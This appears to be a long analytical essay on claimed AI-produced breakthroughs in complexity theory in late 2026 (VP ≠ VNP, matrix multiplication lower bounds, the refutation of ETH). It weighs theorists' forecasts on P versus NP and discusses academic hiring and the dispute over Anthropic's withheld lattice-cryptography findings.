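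The drop after the refutation of ETH is harder to explain. If P equals NP, ETH must be false, so learning that it is false should make P = NP more likely. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of P = NP is the old one, 3%, divided by the prior probability that ETH was false. To get 5%, Aaronson would have had to give ETH a 60% chance of being false. But Gasarch, writing on Computational Complexity, calls ETH widely believed. Someone who also started at 3% but had given ETH only a 20% chance of being false would now put P = NP at 15%, or at 30% if they had given it a 10% chance.

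Aaronson doesn't explain his figures, and he may have chosen them without much calculation. He may also have doubted ETH more than most of his colleagues did. But the details of the refutation offer a better reason for a small change. The new algorithms barely beat exponential time, and only for 3-SAT and its close relatives, which is what one might expect if P ≠ NP and ETH was too strong. If P equaled NP, the search might have turned up a much faster algorithm, or one that worked for all of NP.

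Gasarch gives another reason why one can still believe P ≠ NP without ETH. In notes he wrote about two years earlier and published on 1 November, he listed his grounds for believing several hardness conjectures. One was that many people had looked for fast algorithms and failed. For P ≠ NP, he found the Cook–Levin theorem more compelling, because it implies that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He knew of no comparable theorem for the other conjectures. The theorem doesn't support ETH in the same way, even though ETH concerns 3-SAT, because translating other problems into satisfiability can add many variables. A polynomial-time algorithm would still run in polynomial time after that increase, but the new algorithms would lose their saving.

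In October, Anthropic also refuted two of his other conjectures. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps, and Anthropic reduced the exponent to 1.9992. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes essentially n³ steps, and Anthropic reduced that exponent to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves about 1% of the steps if constant factors stay the same. Refuting P ≠ NP would take a far larger improvement, from nearly exponential time to polynomial time.

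Still, these refutations weaken part of the case for P ≠ NP, which is that attempts to disprove it have failed. Each conjecture had survived years of work by specialists but was refuted within weeks once AI models were applied to such problems. Aaronson expects more surprising algorithms, including some that break cryptosystems now in use. A fast way to factor large numbers wouldn't show that P equals NP, because nobody has proved that factoring is NP-complete. But it would be another case in which decades of failed attempts had made a problem look harder than it was.

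## Whether AI will soon prove P ≠ NP

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was "not far". Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity on 24 November that the question remained "far out of reach for man or machine", and on 3 December that he would not see a proof in his lifetime, though he would be happy to be wrong.

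Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow gave a date. In his first post on VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson wondered whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come the next day, the next month or in a year, and answered "Who the hell knows?" Fortnow was a new graduate student in 1985, so he is presumably thinking of the next few decades. A proof in 2040 would show that Fortnow was wrong without giving much support to Aaronson's view.

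### What Aaronson saw at dinner

VP ≠ VNP alone had not led Aaronson to this forecast. In his post about the result, late in the afternoon of 24 November, he raised his confidence that P ≠ NP is true to 96% but did not predict when it would be proved. Over dinner that evening, he and his friends and colleagues saw that OpenAI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, then found another OpenAI paper, on the Fourier transform.

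The textbook method for multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, so its exponent is 3. In the decades after Strassen's method of 1969, researchers lowered the exponent, ω, from 2.81 to about 2.371, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. Several human theorists soon reproved or extended OpenAI's result, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Three weeks after the release, Shpilka, a specialist, published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

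Lower bounds had hardly improved in all that time. The product has n² entries, and any method has to produce them all, so ω is at least 2. According to Maier, earlier results improved only the constant factor, as in Markus Bläser's bound of 2.5n². OpenAI's new theorem is that every algebraic circuit for the product needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. This exceeds Bläser's bound once n passes about 625. For n = 10,000, the new bound is 500 million operations, compared with Bläser's 250 million. The gap is modest at that size but grows with n, and the theorem rules out the exponent of 2 that many researchers expected.

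The Fourier transform turns N numbers into N weighted sums of them. The standard algorithm, in use since the 1960s, takes about N log N operations, and in October OpenAI improved on that very slightly. The November paper gives the true number as N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as N grows. For 65,536 numbers, ignoring that term and constant factors, this reduces the work from 16 operations per number to 4. OpenAI again proved that no method using only weighted sums can do better.

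### Why the lower bounds were the bigger shock

Aaronson was pleased about the value of ω. Colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that it was 2, but he had never seen a strong argument for that. He was more shocked that AI could prove any lower bound above 2. A lower bound has to cover every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, whereas an algorithm is a single example that anyone can check. Aaronson had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

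Gasarch was just as unprepared. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 25 October 2026), he was happy that 2.25 was a "pretty" number and said he would believe it was optimal if nobody improved it within 23 days. He took the 23 from Bob Beamon's long jump record, which lasted 23 years, and changed years to days because AI works faster. His deadline passed on 17 November, and the proof came a week later.

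On 29 November he admitted on Computational Complexity that a proof of optimality had never occurred to him. He compared this to the ancient problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. For a long time people were sure it couldn't be done, but they had no idea what a proof of that would look like.

Maier explains that OpenAI's proof works by contradiction. Suppose some algorithm achieves an exponent below 9/4. One can then use it to compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, and repeat the compression many times. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the algorithm can't exist. Aaronson similarly describes the VP ≠ VNP proofs as a compression step followed by a contradiction. If the lower bounds share a method, they count for less as separate successes, because they may be several applications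 of one new idea that suits algebraic problems.

Aaronson had considered P ≠ NP and ω > 2 about equally hard, and AI solved the second. Perhaps P ≠ NP is also easier than he thought, or perhaps he had overestimated only the difficulty of ω > 2. He doesn't say why he prefers the first explanation, and he presents his forecast as a feeling.

Judging by the rest of the post, the pace of results seems to have influenced Aaronson too. Yupan Liu, with AI help, had just proved that a powerful quantum computer can convince a skeptical one of as much in two messages as in any longer exchange of reasonable length. In 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity, but Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened. He was used to clues arriving slowly, but now expected "a whole new continent of mathematical truth". He also wrote that the week resembled how he had always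 imagined the start of an AI singularity, a runaway growth in AI's abilities. Someone who expects that growth to continue has less reason to base predictions for the next year on today's models.

### What Fortnow thinks a proof would have to exclude

Fortnow (2026) made his fullest argument in *Respect the P v NP Problem* in June, months before any of these results. He points out that a fast algorithm doesn't have to search for a solution or do anything else that makes sense to people. His example is a "method" that Gasarch invented for deciding whether a network contains k people who are all friends with one another. It calculates the eigenvalues of the table of friendships, which gives a list of numbers, one per person, and answers yes if two numbers in prime positions on the list differ by more than 1/k.

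The method fails, for example, when one person has four friends who don't know each other. The eigenvalues are then 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2. The second and fifth differ by 2, so the method reports three mutual friends where there are none. This small example refutes one algorithm, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every fast algorithm. In December Fortnow added neural networks to the algorithms that a proof must rule out. It would have to show that no setting of a network's weights solves the problem efficiently, although nobody really knows why such networks work as well as they do.

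Several readers objected to this in the comments on the June post. One pointed out that a simple proof rules out every algorithm for the halting problem. The proof constructs a program that runs the supposed algorithm on the program's own code, then runs forever if the algorithm predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. Another reader replied that this proof is easier because the halting problem has no time limit. The construction does fail with a time limit, because the program has to run each algorithm it contradicts. Those algorithms may take n², n³ or any other power of n steps, but the program's own running time must stay below one fixed power of n to remain in NP.

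A third reader mentioned decision trees, a model that counts only how many bits of the input a method reads. In this model, theorists can rule out every method that reads too few bits. For example, finding out whether a list of n bits contains a 1 sometimes requires reading all n bits, because any unread bit could be the only 1. The proof of VP ≠ VNP also rules out infinitely many circuits, so the number of possible algorithms can't be the real obstacle to proving P ≠ NP.

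Fortnow's better argument is that theorists have nothing to build on. In June he wrote that the only way they know to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general is to simulate them, and the relativization barrier shows that simulation and diagonalization alone can't settle P versus NP. On 3 December he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there were still no good approaches. He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, because there is "too much to do on the way".

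A reader named Patrick answered that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days. To be as confident as Fortnow, one would have to believe that humans couldn't settle the question in hundreds of years either. His example was the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, which also seemed to require ruling out every alternative. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler proposed it. Fortnow and Patrick disagree mainly about whether AI can shorten the time a proof would take, and Patrick was much less sure that existing models could do it.

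On 4 November, Fortnow gave a reason to doubt that AI will soon prove P ≠ NP, writing on Computational Complexity that the problem needs new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own". But his co-blogger, Gasarch, had already described a case where AI found a new approach. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colors with a network of 1,581 points. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five, he wrongly assumed it had searched for a larger network.

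OpenAI had instead proved that if five colors were enough, there would be a five-coloring that is well behaved in a certain technical sense, and that no such coloring exists. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colorings before, but had not used them to rule out every five-coloring. This was a smaller step than P versus NP is likely to need, but it counts against a general claim that AI can't find new techniques.

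### How earlier forecasts turned out

Gasarch and Fortnow, who write the blog Computational Complexity, have been candid about their forecasting mistakes. Gasarch reviewed his predictions for the unique games conjecture on the blog, and in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) he published a conversation in which the two agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize problem for a while. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had solved one.

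| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Gasarch: someone will prove the unique games conjecture by 2011 | Nobody did |
| 2016 | Gasarch: someone will prove it by 2026 | AI proved it in 2026 |
| January 2026 | Gasarch: a proof will take another 10 to 20 years | AI proved it the same year |
| 2022 | Fortnow: AI is a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs | By 2026 AI was finding the proofs itself |
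| January 2025 | Fortnow: AI should be able to check well-written proofs with Lean in the "near future" | AI was doing this by 2026 |
| 10 June 2026 | Fortnow: a "huge chasm" separates Erdős's combinatorial conjectures from the Millennium problems | OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 90 days later |
| 1 September 2026 | Fortnow and Gasarch: AI may not solve a Millennium problem for a while | It took seven days |
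| 19 November 2026 | Aaronson: don't be sure that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is years away | Alpöge and Claude's proof came out the next day |

Fortnow made his successful forecast in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025). Aaronson gave his in answer to a question at another dinner, which he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson also has a good record of judging which statements are true. He doubted that ω was 2, and in 2009 he and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about quantum computing that AI proved this November. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), he joked that people should therefore listen to him more. But he had misjudged how hard it would be to prove ω > 2, and a forecast about when P ≠ NP will be proved depends on judging difficulty.

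Apart from Gasarch's first guess, which dates from long before AI could prove such things, the two men's timing errors in the table all come from expecting AI to take longer than it did. That is a good reason to distrust Fortnow's forecast, especially because he has not changed it since June, despite the results on Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He argues that none of these results provides a way to handle polynomial-time computation in general.

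The table is also a biased sample, because people rarely write about an unsolved problem that stayed unsolved. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in October that AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. If the 372 problems in the October release were all of its successes, it had tried more than 3,700. A forecast that AI wouldn't solve the problem that autumn would have been right for over 3,300 of them, at least until the release. Aaronson's run of successes has the same bias, since the companies publish the problems they solve. They may well have tried P versus NP too. Aaronson was certain that the AI companies had noticed the possibility of a proof, and a commenter on his blog told him about a website where people pool money and AI agents to look for one.

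### From algebraic results to Boolean ones

In *Every call* (2026), Aaronson calls VP ≠ VNP "a step toward proving P ≠ NP", and Fortnow considers it a major step toward lower bounds. They differ over how many steps remain. AI solved several other famous problems in stages, often only weeks apart. According to the Riemann hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. In August, Claude and human researchers proved that at least two thirds of them do. AI later proved that none is more than 3/8 away from the line, and the full proof followed in November. Gasarch had asked in September whether the August result was progress toward a solution and whether one would come soon. Lower bounds for the permanent went through similar stages between October and November.

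P versus NP may also have intermediate stages. In June, Fortnow suggested two problems he considered "galactically simpler", and predicted that nobody would solve them either. One is to show that satisfiability has no algorithm that takes about n² steps. The other is to show that any problem a computer can solve quickly with random choices also has a subexponential algorithm without them. A commenter added a third, which is to prove that some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth.

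VP ≠ VNP brings the second of these a little closer through its consequence for polynomial identity testing. But the known way to remove randomness from all such problems requires lower bounds for Boolean circuits, and Aaronson lists no such bounds in his posts of 24 and 25 November.

AI's successes with Boolean problems have mostly been algorithms, such as the one for 3-SAT that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One exception, among the October results that Aaronson singled out, is a proof that a certain class of shallow quantum circuits can't determine whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, a question open since 1999. Theorists proved the same for ordinary shallow circuits in the 1980s, but they still struggle to prove limits on deeper ones. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture also concerns inputs of 0s and 1s. It limits how much a quantum computer can gain on most inputs of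 a yes-or-no problem, but it counts only the input bits the computer reads, not how long it calculates afterward.

On 29 November, Gasarch noted on Computational Complexity that nobody had proved the n^2.25 lower bound on matrix multiplication for Boolean circuits, which can use tricks that algebraic circuits can't. For example, a computer can find 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 with a single multiplication, 2 × 3004 = 6008, and read 6 and 8 from the digits, but an algebraic circuit can't read digits. Multiplying longer numbers takes more work, so the trick may not save anything overall, but a proof for Boolean circuits would have to show that neither it nor any similar trick could help.

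The algebraic results show that AI can prove lower bounds that specialists had been unable to prove for decades, which makes Aaronson's forecast more plausible than it was in October. They are weaker evidence about P versus NP, because they don't show that the same methods work when a computation can manipulate bits freely. A strong lower bound for general Boolean circuits, even for a problem as easy as matrix multiplication, would be much more direct evidence. Gasarch wrote that "the good money" was on such a proof taking a long time, but his own advice was "Just wait 35 days", which would be 3 January 2027.

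## What theorists said it means for their profession and the public

The November proofs thrilled and frightened Aaronson, and he was more open about this than the other theorists. In his 24 November post, he describes drinking wine in his kitchen, although he doesn't much like alcohol. He wouldn't call it sad drinking, and he attributes it to not knowing when a proof of P ≠ NP might arrive. He closes with a toast and a prayer that "this terrifying rollercoaster" will end in a world that he and his children are glad to live in.

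By the next day, awe was the stronger reaction. Aaronson compares the moment to Antonie van Leeuwenhoek first training a microscope on pond water, or Galileo first pointing his telescope at the stars, because theorists could now see details of their subject that had been unclear. The comparison is a little generous to the theorists, since Galileo built his own telescope and could point it where he liked, while the models that proved VP ≠ VNP belong to two companies that had not released them. The post also describes Aaronson and his dinner guests with their phones out, waiting for the next upload to GitHub as if at the foot of Mount Sinai, which fits the theorists' position better.

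He says readers may despise the companies for "bulldozing our garden" or love them for opening a new vista, as long as they don't deny that AI is solving the problems. He felt a singularity beginning that week, and hopes it will "merely" be one for the corner of the world that deals with hard math problems. He says this would take luck, and gives no reason why it should stop there.

Ben Livshits of Imperial College London was more restrained. According to 张, he told *New Scientist* that AI can now do research-level mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that its long-term effect on research deserves careful thought.

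### Judging theorists in the age of AI

Four days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs came out, Fortnow (2026) asked in *How Will We Judge?* how departments should now choose doctoral students and professors. AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write papers, so there will be more papers. It is also hard to tell what an author contributed to a paper that AI helped write. A department might end up rewarding good prompting or access to more expensive models.

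Scientific American describes a case that shows how hard this can be. A researcher named Ragavan submitted a paper on the same day that Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted one proving the same result. Both papers credited the core ideas to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the open question earlier that month at the Simons Institute, a research center for the theory of computing. Anyone assessing these researchers would have to decide how much credit they deserve for recognizing a good question, asking the model and checking its answer.

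The usual sources of information about a candidate don't help much. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Many papers now disclose how their authors used AI, but Fortnow expects people to word these disclosures carefully, or misleadingly, once committees start to rely on them. Recommendation letters were already so positive that readers had to discount them, and AI now seems to write many of them. One commenter said he would ignore any letter he could recognize as AI-written, because he would assume the recommender didn't think much of the candidate.

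Fortnow also considers using AI to assess applicants. AI would read applications more thoroughly than professors do, especially those from less familiar universities, and an AI interview could test how well candidates understand their own research. He suspects departments would feel queasy about this.

He recommends two guidelines from a statement by a group of theory faculty. The first is to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, which the candidate chooses, along with any number of earlier ones. The second is to test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example in a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

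The limit removes most of the reward for producing papers in bulk, but it favors candidates who started earlier. Someone with ten papers from before July 2026 can submit thirteen, while a student who began research that autumn can submit three. This may be deliberate, since older papers are better evidence of what a person can do without today's models, but the difference will matter less each year as fewer applicants have papers from before the cutoff. The limit also doesn't remove the advantage of expensive models, which may help a candidate produce three excellent papers as easily as thirty mediocre ones. The test of understanding does more to reduce that advantage, because candidates have to explain the work themselves.

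Fortnow had tried something similar as a department chair, asking each applicant to upload a single paper, though he wasn't sure the papers were always read. He approves of the new guidelines but wonders why it took AI for the field to put quality ahead of quantity.

### The spanning tree algorithm

Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the connecting network with the lowest total weight, is a good example of the work these committees will have to judge.

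Suppose four towns A, B, C and D want to share a power grid, and the possible lines cost 1 (A to B), 2 (B to C), 3 (A to C), 4 (C to D) and 5 (B to D). A simple method considers the lines from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. It builds the first two, skips A to C because B already connects those towns, and builds C to D, for a total of 7. This method always gives the cheapest grid, but sorting the lines takes more than linear time, meaning the work per line grows with the size of the network.

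Theorists had found much faster methods. A linear-time algorithm that makes random choices already existed, and Aaronson describes the best algorithm without random choices as "ridiculously *close*" to linear. Its running time had an extra factor α(n), the inverse of the Ackermann function. The Ackermann function grows so fast that its inverse is at most 4 for any network a computer could store. Removing the factor makes no practical difference, but theorists wanted to know whether it was possible. Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem.

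The main ideas came from AI "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Khanna and his coauthors put it. Traditionally, the person who has the main idea gets most of the credit, and checking and rewriting count for much less. Here people did only the checking and rewriting, which is also the work that would best prepare them for a chalk talk. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper came out with less human checking than this.

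### VNP, VPN and encryption

Many people outside the field wanted to know whether the new results had broken encryption. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that people were hounding him about cryptography. Two days later he published a satirical phone call in which a reporter from a financial newsletter asks whether the proof of "VP=VPN" breaks cryptography, and then which cryptocurrencies to sell. The reporter confuses Valiant's class VNP with a VPN, or virtual private network, a service that encrypts internet traffic. He also gets the theorem backwards, since the proofs showed that VP and VNP are not equal. The dialogue is a joke, so it is not evidence of how common the mix-up was.

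VP ≠ VNP can't be used to break a cipher because it is a lower bound. It means that computing permanents takes many operations, whereas breaking a cipher requires a method that takes few. Also, no widely used cipher depends on permanents.

Basu and Sabin (2026) also mention the two proofs in *AI's assault on the impossible*, an Axios article about the danger to encryption if AI were to prove P = NP. The proofs are weak evidence that P ≠ NP, which Basu and Sabin do explain is what most computer scientists believe. They also quote Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, who points out that even P = NP would make ciphers breakable only in theory. For example, a method that takes n²⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but for a 2,048-bit key it would need 2²²⁰ steps, far more than any computer could carry out.

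A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't make encryption safe either. Aaronson explains in the dialogue that secure cryptography based on hard problems requires P ≠ NP, but that P ≠ NP alone doesn't guarantee it. To illustrate this, he starts to describe the five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo set out in 1995, but the caller interrupts him.

| World | What is true there | What encryption can do |
|---|---|---|
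| Algorithmica | P = NP | Almost nothing is safe in principle |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard cases, but typical cases are easy | Almost nothing is safe |
| Pessiland | Typical cases are hard, but nobody can create hard cases together with their solutions | Almost nothing is safe |
| Minicrypt | People can create hard cases with known solutions, but public-key encryption is impossible | People who already share a secret key can communicate safely |
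| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Strangers can communicate safely |

P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. A cipher needs problems that are hard in nearly every instance, and whoever creates the key must know the solution. RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on two large primes being easy to multiply but seemingly hard to recover from their product. Even in Cryptomania, someone might find a fast way to factor, and people would then have to switch to another system.

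### What Anthropic had found

The rumors of late November had a basis. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, Anthropic had shown several members of this panel of cryptographers a set of results on lattice cryptography on 16 November. Lattice cryptography is a leading candidate to replace RSA, which a large quantum computer could break.

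Many lattice systems hide a secret in linear equations with small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3, and all arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 17. The equation 5s₁ + 7s₂ should give 14, but the system publishes 15. The equation 4s₁ + 8s₂ should give 15, but the system publishes 14. Gaussian elimination multiplies the first equation by 4 and the second by 5, then subtracts, which leaves 5s₂ = 7 and the wrong answer s₂ = 15. These steps turn two errors of size 1 into one of size 9. Real systems have hundreds of unknowns, so trying every secret is impractical.

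Storing all those coefficients takes a lot of space. Structured lattices save most of it by generating further equations from one list of n coefficients, shifting the list and changing some signs. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. A lattice's rank grows with the number of such lists the system combines. For a fixed rank, the algorithm runs in n^(O(log n)) time, which is quasi-polynomial, slightly more than polynomial and much less than experts had expected.

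In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) at first concluded from the paper's title that these structured problems were no longer hard for quantum computers. After the paper came out, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on actual encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth. This matters for ML-KEM, the US key-exchange standard, because it keeps n at 256 and raises the rank for more security.

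CIRG found that the attack needs vastly more computation to break ML-KEM and its companion for digital signatures, ML-DSA, than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. It also requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has. But the group expected the attack to improve soon. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit.

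### The dispute over the rumors

On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the AI companies were withholding "one or more bombshells" in cryptography. He was much less confident about what they were and didn't want to spread unverified rumors. According to *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026), someone claimed on Twitter that Friday that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. The Guardian repeated the "bombshell" claim on Saturday, and Elon Musk endorsed the RSA rumor on Sunday. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a post warning that anyone would soon be able to impersonate any website.

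Aaronson was one of several sources of the speculation. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists vague social media posts by employees among the clues. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds it ironic that the announcement of CIRG, a group meant to give measured advice, also fed the speculation.

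Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known the title. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the title but hard to reverse. The secret came out when Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same code. Anthropic released the papers later that day, 30 November.

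Benjamin Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, blamed Anthropic for the panic. He told Quanta Magazine that "these guys irresponsibly let a rumor mill run amok". In a post, Recht argues that Anthropic had no need to hold the papers back, and that a company that claims to care about safety and dangerous information should have known better. He also criticizes Aaronson, whom he calls a "doomsday preacher", and the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed.

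Aaronson agrees with part of this. He doesn't understand why Anthropic didn't release the paper once rumors were circulating, given that it posed no imminent threat. In his defense, he says that he refused to lie when readers asked him directly, and that he had tried to tell everyone the known result was no danger to current encryption. His dialogue of 27 November contains that assurance, but by then the word "bombshells" had been public for two days, and it was vague enough to encourage readers to imagine the worst.

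Recht goes too far when he calls the algorithm a "total nothing result". CIRG took it seriously as a theoretical advance, and according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes, Anthropic had less "long-term confidence" in two post-quantum standards because of it. The two-week delay also gave outside experts time to prepare an assessment, published the same day as the papers. The security researcher Matt Blaze (2026) defended the research itself, writing that there is much to criticize about Anthropic, but not its attempts at disruptive discoveries, because "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers". Recht's complaint is about how the company handled the news, which Blaze's defense doesn't address.

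Neither company seems to have replied to Recht directly. The closest thing to a reply was a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers or to NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

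The statement confirms that the companies had findings about cryptography now in use, much as some of the rumors claimed. Recht had written on 1 December as if the lattice papers were the only findings. The companies didn't name the affected systems, so whether RSA is among them remains unknown. Consulting the government is a good reason to keep quiet about those weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic held back the lattice papers, which it says are unrelated.
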